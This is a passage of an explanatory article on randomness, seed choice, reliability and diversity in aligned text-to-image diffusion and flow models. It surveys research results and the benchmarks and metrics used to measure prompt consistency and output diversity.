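# Control and diversity in aligned image generators

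## Where does the randomness in an image generator come from?

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. Because the noise differs on each run, the same prompt gives different pictures, and one good picture is weak evidence that the next will be good. Developers therefore try to "align" these models, that is, to make the pictures follow the prompt and suit human taste more reliably. Researchers have repeatedly found that the pictures become more alike after alignment.

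Such a generator is called a diffusion model or, in a close variant, a flow model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as a default choice for making images from text, citing Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 as examples.

### Learning to remove noise

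To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers: a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. To train a diffusion model, developers take a picture x from a large collection and add Gaussian noise to it, which means an independent random draw from a bell curve for every number in the list. The result is a noisy picture

z = x + σε

where ε is the noise and σ is its strength. (Many versions also shrink x as the noise grows, which complicates the formulas without changing the idea.) The network receives z, the noise level and the picture's caption, and has to predict ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that went in. This happens at every noise level, from a faint grain up to a level at which nothing of the picture survives.

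No network can do this perfectly, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Under a squared-error penalty, the best answer is the average of those clean pictures, weighted by how plausible each is. As a toy case, suppose that a picture is a single number and that the training collection holds equal shares of −1 and +1. Under heavy noise (σ = 3), a noisy value of 0.5 is almost equally likely to have come from either number, and the best guess at the clean value is about 0.06, close to the midpoint. Under light noise (σ = 0.5), the same 0.5 almost certainly started as +1, and the best guess rises to 0.96. The heavy-noise guess is a blur of the two possible pictures and matches neither, which is why a generator has to remove the noise gradually, with a new prediction at each stage.

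The average clean picture has a useful link to probability. An identity that statisticians call Tweedie's formula gives it as

average clean picture = z + σ² · ∇ log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability density of noisy pictures at that noise level, and ∇ log p(z) is the score, the direction in which a small change to z raises its log-probability fastest. A network that predicts the noise has also learned the score, which equals the predicted noise divided by −σ. Lai and colleagues explain that the score is convenient to learn because, unlike p itself, it can be computed without summing over every possible picture to make the probabilities add up to one. That sum is infeasible for lists of this length. Real photographs fill only a thin sliver of the space of possible number lists, and outside it the score of clean pictures may not exist. Adding noise spreads the probability over the whole space,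 so the score points in a useful direction from any starting place.

Flow models work much like diffusion models but are simpler to describe (*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models*, 2026). Developers mix a picture x with noise ε according to a time t between 0 and 1, so that z = (1 − t)ε + tx, and train the network to predict the velocity x − ε, the straight line from the noise to the picture. Again, the network can only learn the average velocity over all the pairs of picture and noise that might have produced z. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual training of diffusion models is a special case of this scheme, with a different mixing path and a different quantity to predict. The same account of control and diversity can cover both families.

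### From noise to a picture

The sampler is the procedure that uses the trained network to turn noise into an image. It draws a list of Gaussian random numbers, then repeatedly runs the network on the list to get a prediction and moves the list a small step in the direction the prediction implies. The two main types of sampler differ in whether they add more noise along the way.

A stochastic sampler does. If g is the rate at which the noising process adds noise, then in the simplest version each backward step of length Δt is

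z ← z + g² · score · Δt + g · √Δt · fresh noise

A deterministic sampler takes a smaller push and adds nothing:

z ← z + ½ · g² · score · Δt

The first rule approximates a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion with a random term. The second approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE), usually called the probability-flow ODE, which has no random term, so the second procedure is deterministic apart from the initial noise (*A Sharp Convergence Theory for The Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models*, 2024).

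The stochastic and deterministic samplers produce the same range of images because fresh noise, though unpredictable for any one image, has a predictable effect on a large population of them. It spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones, thinning the crowded regions at exactly the same rate as a smooth drift of strength ½ · g² · score away from them would. In the stochastic sampler, the noise therefore cancels half the effect that the full push towards more probable images has on the population, leaving the half-strength push of the deterministic sampler. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the factor of one half this way. The general result rests on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes under drift and noise together. Lai and colleagues also check it by elementary algebra for data that follow a single bell curve, where the mean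 and the variance obey the same two equations under either sampler.

In the toy collection of −1 and +1, the deterministic sampler always takes a positive starting value to +1 and a negative one to −1. With the stochastic sampler, a start slightly above zero can still cross zero and end at −1. With either sampler, half of the runs end at each value.

The equality is exact only if the network has learned the score exactly and the steps are infinitely small. Lipman and colleagues point out that in practice both training and simulation introduce errors, and that the best amount of fresh noise is not known in advance, though developers can tune it by experiment. In a toy problem with two Gaussians, *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024) found that the deterministic sampler, run in finite steps, underestimated the variance of the target, so its outputs were too close together.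 Stochastic samplers avoided this bias but gave noisier estimates. The toy problem doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial image generator, but it does show that the choice of sampler can reduce variety even before anyone tries to control the output.

Computers produce "random" noise from a formula that starts with a number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same noise. To make an image repeatable with a deterministic sampler, the seed only needs to fix the initial noise. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that this is not enough for a stochastic sampler, because the noise at every later step also influences the image. The seed must then fix the later noise too.

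Some image generators have no initial noise. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, codes that each stand for a piece of the image, and produce it one token at a time, much as a language model produces text. Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe OpenAI's first DALL-E as a model of this type. The method rests on the chain rule of probability,

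p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program draws one. The randomness therefore comes from hundreds or thousands of draws, each of which constrains the later ones, though a seed can still fix all of them.

### What "two dogs in a park" leaves open

The prompt "two dogs in a park" fixes a number, a species and a place. It leaves open the dogs' breeds, ages and poses, the season, the light, the camera distance, whether people are present, and whether the picture is a photograph or a pencil drawing. The conditional distribution is the range of images a model can produce for this prompt and the probability of each. To sample from it, developers keep the same sampling rules but replace the ordinary score with the conditional score, ∇ log p(z | prompt), which is the direction in which z becomes more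 probable given the prompt.

This distribution usually has several clusters, called modes. If the training collection held many golden retrievers on sunlit lawns and few greyhounds in the snow, a model that has learned it well will have a large cluster of retriever pictures and a small cluster of greyhound pictures. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) represents the conditional distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, one per mode. Under heavy noise, the modes blur together and the score pulls every sample towards their common average. As the noise falls, the space divides into basins, each leading to a different mode. With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise therefore determines both the picture's mode and its smaller details.

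So a set of images can be diverse in two ways, and a generator can lose one kind of diversity while keeping the other. The images can cover several modes, such as retrievers and greyhounds, or they can vary within one mode, such as retrievers in different poses.

"Two dogs in a park" is equally true of the retrievers and the greyhounds, so the weight the model gives each mode comes from the training data and from whatever developers did to the model afterwards. The model also gives some probability to pictures that don't satisfy the prompt, such as those with one dog, three dogs, or two dogs that share a leg. Jin and colleagues observe that the learned conditional score is often too weak to hold the output to the prompt. Classifier-free guidance compensates for this by exaggerating the difference between the model's prompted and unprompted predictions.

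### Reproducibility, prompt consistency and reliability

People who call a generator "consistent" may mean different things. One is reproducibility, which means that the same seed gives the same image if the model, prompt, sampler and sampler settings also stay the same. For example, if seed 41 gives three dogs in a park, every run under those conditions will give the same three dogs, whether or not the image is good.

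Prompt consistency is whether a single image shows what its prompt asks for, and the picture from seed 41 does not. Reliability is a property of the whole conditional distribution. It is the share of seeds for which a stated requirement holds, such as that exactly two dogs appear or that the picture contains no garbled lettering. If 70 seeds in every 100 give exactly two dogs, the reliability is 70 per cent, and the chance that four independent images are all correct is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. A user who sees one correct picture and generates three more will usually get at least one failure.

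Users encountered this problem before diffusion models became common. Liu and Chilton studied VQGAN+CLIP, an older system that repeatedly adjusts an image to match a text. They compared nine seeds across 144 combinations of subject and style and were surprised to find that quality varied significantly with the seed. Their two raters agreed only slightly on which images stood out, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but their advice to try several seeds before judging a prompt is still sensible.

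A model can meet a requirement reliably and still produce varied images. A model that draws exactly two dogs for every seed might vary everything else, or it might return the same image of two retrievers every time. Either way, it scores 100 per cent on the number of dogs, so that score does not measure how varied the images are.

### Scoring images and measuring the distance from the base model

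To make a generator more reliable, developers need an automatic way to judge its images. They can use a reward model, a network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score. Developers commonly train it on pairs of images in which people have marked the one they prefer. In the setting that Yang and colleagues study, the reward model scores only the finished image, not the noisy stages before it.

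A generator trained only to raise this score can drift far from what it originally learned, so developers also measure the drift. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q), the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over images x drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, but it is not symmetric. Suppose a base model (the pretrained generator before any adjustment) draws retrievers half the time and terriers the other half, while an adjusted model draws the same retrievers and no terriers. The divergence of the adjusted model from the base, D(adjusted ‖ base), is log 2, or about 0.69. D(base ‖ adjusted) is infinite, because the base model draws terriers and the adjusted model never does.

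Yang and colleagues combine the two quantities by maximizing the reward minus a penalty for divergence from the pretrained model. Reward fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, often takes this form. The penalty limits how far the distribution moves, but it is a single number and doesn't show which kinds of pictures were lost. Someone who types "two dogs in a park" would be glad to lose the pictures with three dogs, but may well want to keep the pencil drawings and the pictures with terriers or snow. Which methods narrow the distribution only where the user wants?

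## How far does the seed decide whether a prompt is followed?

The simplest way to narrow a generator's output is to choose which seeds it may use. This helps only if some seeds do better than others across many prompts. Researchers have found such seeds, at least for prompts that ask for a particular number of objects. This is surprising because a seed only selects one draw of noise, which has no connection with what the prompt describes.

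### Five seeds and four objects

*Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022, to generate pictures of four objects, varying the kind of object and the setting. Each of five seeds was used for 480 images, and a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0 per cent of its images, and the other four did so in 31.9, 31.0, 29.0 and 28.3 per cent. If all five seeds were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 experiments.

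Nearly all of that evidence comes from the best seed. The same statistical test on the other four alone gives a p-value of about 0.6, so those four could well be equally good. The best seed's advantage carried over to kinds of object that had not appeared in the first round, where 38.3 per cent of its 120 images were correct, against 17.5 per cent for the worst seed. The seed therefore affected how often images were correct, but even the best one failed more often than it succeeded.

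### How noise turns into layout

Li and colleagues think that the seed affects the count through the layout. Stable Diffusion uses cross-attention to link parts of the picture to words in the prompt, and a map of these links shows where the model is placing an object. The researchers averaged the maps over 64 images for each of eight seeds and found that each seed tended to place objects in its own areas of the picture. When they asked for two objects, seed 50 tended to put them side by side along a diagonal with plenty of room, and 14 of its 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into very small areas, and only three of its 16 images were correct.

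This explanation fits the order in which an image forms. *CountSteer* (2025) tracked denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the rough arrangement and number of objects emerge within the first few steps. The picture is still mostly initial noise at that stage, so a chance pattern in the noise can determine where the dogs will stand, and the later steps fill in the detail.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found similar biases in a much larger study, which used 1,024 seeds and more than 22,000 prompts to generate about 46 million images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the faster SDXL Turbo. For a given kind of object, its position, size and distance from the camera depended largely on the seed, even when the adjective in the prompt changed. Some seeds tended to produce grey images or images with borders. A classifier was more than 99.9 per cent accurate at identifying which of the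 1,024 seeds had produced an image.

The same researchers ranked 1,024 seeds by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real photographs, where lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best "golden" seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely held on a second set of prompts. But drawing from 65 golden seeds instead of all the seeds improved the score only from 19.33 to 19.05, because the best and worst seeds are extremes and an ordinary seed is already close to the good ones.

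Random seeds also scored better than the best single seed, at 19.33 against 21.60 (lower is better). The scores come from different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but the result makes sense because a single seed repeats certain layouts across images, unlike a collection of real photographs.

### What reliable seeds gain and cost

To find good seeds, Li and colleagues tested 100, generating 60 images per seed for each number of objects from two to six. They ranked the seeds separately for each number and used the top three on new objects. Accuracy rose from 37.5 to 43.0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3 to 40.3 per cent on PixArt-α, a model with a different architecture. For spatial relations, such as a dove on top of a basketball, it rose from 17.8 to 23.4 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 22.7 to 25.6 per cent on PixArt-α.

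The gains were uneven. On Stable Diffusion, accuracy for three objects rose from 43.3 to 62.5 per cent, while accuracy for two and for five objects fell slightly. Using the top ten seeds instead of the top three brought almost no improvement (37.8 per cent), yet the top twenty reached 42.0 per cent. Seeds ranked fourth to tenth should not be worse than those ranked eleventh to twentieth, so the low figure for the top ten is probably due to chance. With 600 test images, the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points. A real gain is likely because all four overall comparisons improved, but its size is uncertain.

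The researchers concede that restricting the seeds "inevitably reduces output diversity". With three seeds and a deterministic sampler, each prompt has exactly three possible pictures. Yet recall, their measure of diversity, fell only from 76.7 to 73.9 per cent. Recall is the share of reference images that fall within the range covered by the generated ones. They computed it on images pooled from all the test prompts, and such a pool can look varied even when each prompt yields only a few pictures.

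To avoid the restriction, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images from the best seeds, hoping that every seed would then produce good layouts. Stable Diffusion's accuracy when generating from random seeds rose to 48.5 per cent, and to 51.3 per cent when they also corrected the training captions. But training on images from random seeds with corrected captions reached 49.2 per cent, so accurate captions could account for most of the improvement. The good seeds mattered more on PixArt-α, where training on their images gave 41.0 per cent without corrected captions, against 38.2 per cent for images from random seeds with corrected captions. On Stable Diffusion, the best version of this training also reduced diversity slightly more than restricting the seeds did, as measured by recall, which fell to 71.3 per cent.

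### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The models in those experiments are now outdated. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, both from 2024, and fine-tuned them on artificial pictures of one to fifty objects against a grey background. Exact accuracy stayed below 23 per cent, and neither larger models nor more training images consistently improved it. In prompts for 30 to 50 objects, each initial noise tended to produce a particular number of objects, and half of all the images clustered around these numbers regardless of the number requested.

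Zhao and colleagues then built a layout with the requested number of objects into the initial noise, and accuracy rose from 20.0 to 85.3 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between seeds and counts, because they changed the noise and the count followed. However, the test doesn't directly repeat the five-seed experiment, and few users request as many as 40 objects. In more natural scenes with two to six objects, the same kind of change raised accuracy from 74.8 to 86.3 per cent, so the noise still mattered, but much less.

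Other recent work also finds that the noise matters. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) raised predicted human-preference scores on SDXL and FLUX by reshaping the initial noise. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, still call the results of diffusion models "notoriously sensitive" to the seed. Their method ranks seeds separately for each prompt, based on how the model attends to the prompt's main words in the first few steps. A seed that suits one prompt may not suit another, which limits the use of any universal list of golden seeds.

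*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) generated images from neutral prompts with Qwen-Image, a newer model, and scored how far each image leaned towards a stereotype. Across about 600 test items, the scores from two different seeds had a correlation of 0.62. So differences between prompts that persist across seeds explain roughly 62 per cent of the variation in single-image scores, and the seed and scoring errors explain the rest.

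In the same experiment, items that had shown a strong lean on the first few seeds averaged +1.73 on those seeds but only +1.20 on three new ones, so part of the original effect was luck. A seed that ranks first in a search of 100 candidates has probably been lucky too, and will tend to do less well on new prompts.

### Why benchmark averages barely move

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the seed's influence is negligible. They ran a benchmark of 1,060 prompts with five seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-dev. The benchmark breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions (is there a dog, is it on the grass) and reports the percentage of yes answers. This percentage had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.6 points between seeds.

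It is negligible for the average, but single prompts may still vary a great deal. Suppose that one seed gets the dogs right and the boats wrong, and another seed does the reverse. Both have the same average, yet someone who wants dogs will care which seed comes up. More generally, if the score for a single prompt varies between seeds with standard deviation s, and different prompts vary independently, then the average over N prompts varies with standard deviation

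s / √N

With the users' original prompts, Wu and colleagues measured a spread of 0.43 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.21 points on FLUX-dev. Multiplied by the square root of 1,060 (about 32.6), these would correspond to about 14 and 7 points for a single prompt. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of these spreads, but a steady average is clearly compatible with large swings on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute the stability partly to averaging over many prompts and partly to seeds mainly changing the layout, with little effect on content. The second reason fails when the layout determines the content, for example when a cramped arrangement leaves out a dog.

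The reliable seeds need a further explanation, because their advantage recurs from prompt to prompt and so does not average out in this way. A broad benchmark dilutes this advantage because only some of its prompts ask for a number, and a picture of three dogs in the snow still earns most of the points for "four dogs in the snow". Five arbitrary seeds will also usually be ordinary ones, like the four in the experiment by Li and colleagues that differed by less than four points.

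Developers also use averages to choose between prompts. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rewrites a user's prompt many times and ranks the versions by their average consistency over several seeds. A version that scores 100, 100, 100 and 0 averages 75, so it ranks above one that scores 70 every time. This suits a user who will pick the best of four images, but not one who needs every image to be usable.

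### The chance that all four images are right

Suppose that a developer reports that 75 per cent of images follow their prompts, and that a user generates four images of one prompt with independent seeds. If every prompt succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the chance that all four images are correct is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. If half of the prompts always succeed and the other half succeed 50 per cent of the time, the average is still 75 per cent, but the chance for a randomly chosen prompt is

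½ · 1⁴ + ½ · 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.53

| How success is spread over prompts | Average success | Chance that all four images are right |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Three quarters always succeed, one quarter never do | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An average success rate of 75 per cent is therefore compatible with a chance of four correct images anywhere from 0.32 to 0.75. When success varies between prompts, the average chance is higher because some prompts are reliable, but the failures are concentrated on particular users. In the second case, someone with one of the harder prompts has only a one-in-sixteen chance of four correct images. To promise anything about sets of images, a developer has to measure each prompt's reliability over many seeds.

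### How many clean images show that failures are rare?

For some requirements, even one failure matters. An image service for children, for instance, might have to keep nudity out of every picture. Suppose that a developer generates n images independently and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

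(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using log(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. At this level of confidence, 300 clean images rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent. A service that makes a million images a day at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 bad ones daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean images.

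The limit also applies only to the prompts that the developer tested. Three hundred images of "two dogs in a park" without a failure are little evidence about two children on a beach. When a test covers many prompts, the limit on the average failure rate doesn't apply to each prompt. If the developer makes 30 images for each of 100 prompts and sees no failure, the average failure rate over those prompts is probably below 0.1 per cent, but any one prompt could still fail almost 10 per cent of the time because it was tested with only 30 images. The limit extends to future users only if the test prompts are a random sample of what those users will type. Such a sample is unlikely to include the prompts that people would choose to provoke a failure.

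Random testing can support a claim that failures are rare, but it cannot establish that there are none. If every image must meet a requirement, the system needs a further safeguard, such as checking each finished image before the user sees it.

### What fixing the seed solves

With a fixed seed, a developer can reproduce a bad image to study it, or compare two versions of a model from the same starting noise, but the model is no more likely to follow a new prompt.

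Using the same seed does not guarantee the same image. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image generators on three types of graphics processor. They compared images made singly with images made in batches, which commercial services use to save time. Repeating a run in exactly the same setting always gave the same image, but changing the batch usually changed the image. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. The batch size can change that order, and the small differences can grow as the image takes shape.

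The effect of batching varied by model. With SDXL, every image changed when generated in a batch, but on average by only about two levels on the 255-level colour scale. Emu3.5 builds images token by token and made no random draws in this test, yet none of its 100 batched images matched the version generated alone, and many had a visibly different structure. HiDream-O1 produced identical images alone and in a batch in two of its three numerical formats. Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, but some pictures with digits and counters were visibly worse. A safety audit that generates images one at a time may therefore examine different images from those users receive.

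Users of hosted models may not be able to set the seed. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) drew 50 images per prompt from each of several models. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, accessed through an outside service, the researchers planned to set seeds where the interface allowed it and otherwise repeat the request.

Fixed seeds can support a guarantee that prompts are followed only when a service offers a closed list of prompts, allows a few seeds for each, and keeps the hardware and batch settings constant. Its developers can then inspect every image it will ever produce. But each prompt has only as many images as it has seeds, and the guarantee doesn't cover new prompts. With these restrictions, it would be simpler to store the approved images and do without the generator.

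## How are prompt consistency and diversity measured?

Developers can score prompt consistency one image at a time, but to measure diversity they have to compare several images generated from the same prompt, so the two properties need different tools. A tool that worked well when it was introduced can become misleading as generators improve.

### Checking an image against its prompt

CLIPScore, one of the older measures, uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation is fast, but *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that the score does not correlate strongly with human judgement. A single embedding summarises the whole prompt, so a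 third dog in the picture may hardly change the score for "two dogs in a park".

Other measures put questions about the image to a visual question-answering (VQA) model. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model breaks each prompt into questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the VQA model answers correctly. Its test set has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. VQAScore needs only one question per image:

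VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show [prompt]?")

VQAScore is a probability, so it distinguishes a confident yes from a doubtful one. TIFA does not, but it shows which part of the prompt the generator got wrong.

*GenEval*, a benchmark from 2023, checks images against their prompts using an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. The benchmark's 553 prompts specify one or two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, or a relative position such as "left of". A program counts the boxes and compares their coordinates, and CLIP identifies the colours. On images from generators of that time, GenEval's results matched human judgements in 83 per cent of cases, and in 91 per cent of the cases where the human judges were unanimous.

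### Benchmarks that fall behind the generators

Those agreement figures no longer hold. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of GenEval images from eight generators. GenEval's scores were within about three points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

| Generator | GenEval score | Score from human raters |
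|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The errors change the ranking of models. GenEval scores Bagel three points higher than Gemini, but the human raters scored it five points lower. Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the detector, which was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table in a different style, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the image as incorrect.

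*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image composition, reports a similar problem. GenEval marked 227 of the method's images as failures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied their prompts. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but the result fits the human study.

GenEval has also become too easy. When a language model expanded the prompts, the raters gave all four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art scores of at least 94.8 per cent, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

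GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval, has 800 prompts built from three to ten "atoms", each an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. In human ratings, the best generator got 85.3 per cent of atoms right but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts. This is roughly what independent errors would produce. If each atom is right with probability 0.853, a whole prompt of n atoms is right with probability 0.853ⁿ, which is below one half for five or more atoms and averages about 0.38 over prompts of three to ten atoms.

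To score these prompts automatically, Kamath and colleagues ask one question per atom and take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the VQA model gives to the correct answers. If four atoms score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so one clear failure lowers the geometric mean more. This score, Soft-TIFA, ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5 per cent of the time, against 92.4 per cent for VQAScore and 91.6 per cent for TIFA. VQAScore also became less accurate on generators newer than the VQA model it uses. Soft-TIFA stayed more accurate, though Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that it may also lose accuracy.

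Some other recent benchmarks use a large commercial model as the judge. *Echo-4o* (2025) introduced GenEval++, which uses GPT-4.1 to grade images for 280 complex prompts. Kamath and colleagues prefer open models because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, making the measurement impossible to repeat. *DynEval* (2026) trains its own judge to assess prompt consistency and image quality together. This helps distinguish between two correct images of unequal quality, but a combined score is less useful for finding out what went wrong.

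GenOlympiad uses 801 harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. For most of the hard questions, a vision model marks the relevant objects and an ordinary program does the counting or geometry. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every requirement in only 23.9 per cent of the tasks. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 per cent, which rose to 33.0 per cent when a language model rewrote the prompts first. Recent generators score about 90 per cent on GenEval, so a consistency score means little without the prompts used to measure it. GenOlympiad drops any task in which the marking fails, so the generators are not all scored on exactly the same tasks.

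### Scores learned from human preferences

ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series are reward models. The usual way to learn from people's choices is to give each image x a reward r(x) and assume that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An image that scores one point higher than another then has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over it. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 11 on one scale cannot be compared with a score of 1 on another.

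People choose an image for many reasons, including its colours, its finish and whether it matches the prompt. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, warn that preference scores such as ImageReward and HPSv3 therefore mix prompt consistency with general preference. They also report the LAION aesthetic score, which is calculated from the image alone. In their tests on Qwen-Image, a method that rewrote prompts raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.35, while VQAScore, which measures prompt consistency, fell from 0.889 to 0.725. Preference scores also tend to favour strongly guided images, which can bias comparisons between guidance settings.

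None of these scores measures diversity, since a generator could get the best possible average by repeating its highest-scoring image.

### Comparing generated images with real ones

Some diversity measures compare the generated images with a reference set of real ones. FID, the distance behind the ranking of golden seeds, converts every image into an embedding with a network called Inception and fits a Gaussian to each set. If the Gaussians have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

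FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If each embedding were a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, FID would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose the real images have a standard deviation of 2. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1 gets an FID of 1, and so does a generator with the right standard deviation and a mean that is off by 1. Only the first has lost spread, so FID alone cannot show whether diversity has fallen.

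Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region covered by the real ones. Recall, which Li and colleagues applied to their reliable seeds, is the share of real images that fall within the region covered by the generated ones. A common way to define a region is to draw a ball around each image that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Broken images can then inflate recall, because a generated image far from all the others gets a huge ball, which may take in many real images that the generator could never produce. A variant called coverage draws the balls around the real images instead and counts how many contain at least one generated image.

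All these measures depend on the reference set. Measuring diversity for one prompt would require many real pictures that fit it, and no such collection exists for unusual prompts like "a purple flamingo behind a metal croissant". Developers therefore often pool images from many prompts, as Li and colleagues did, but this can hide a lack of variety among the images for each prompt.

### Comparing generated images with one another

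Without a reference set, developers can measure how much the images for one prompt differ from each other. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a pretrained network and compares the outputs of several layers. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), LPIPS takes a weighted distance at each position, then averages over positions and layers. Moving the same dog from left to right may therefore count as a large change. DreamSim, which was trained on human judgements of images with larger differences, is better suited to comparing whole scenes.

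For n images, the usual diversity score is the average distance d over all pairs:

average distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on the loss of diversity during fine-tuning, measures diversity by the squared DreamSim distance between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. It uses 40 prompts with 40 images each, which gives 780 pairs per prompt.

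The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. It starts from an n × n matrix K whose entries are the similarities between images, with 1 for identical images and 0 for entirely dissimilar ones. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, provided that the similarity function meets a standard mathematical condition (K must be positive semidefinite). The eigenvalues can then play the role of probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

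Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 = 0

Take four images.

- If all four are identical, every entry of K is 1. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is e⁰ = 1.
- If they form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common, K splits into two blocks of ones. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2.
- If they are entirely dissimilar, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues are ¼, the entropy is log 4, and the score is 4.

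The average distance can miss differences that the Vendi score picks up. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the two compare as follows:

| Four images | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

A set with three copies of the same picture can have the same average distance as a set of four moderately different pictures, but a much lower Vendi score. The average distance also becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large sample divided equally among m unrelated groups, it is about 1 − 1/m. As the number of groups doubles from two to four to eight, the average distance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

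A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images, so comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size. It also gives little weight to rare modes. Nine identical retrievers and one unrelated greyhound score 1.38, close to a set with no variety at all. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

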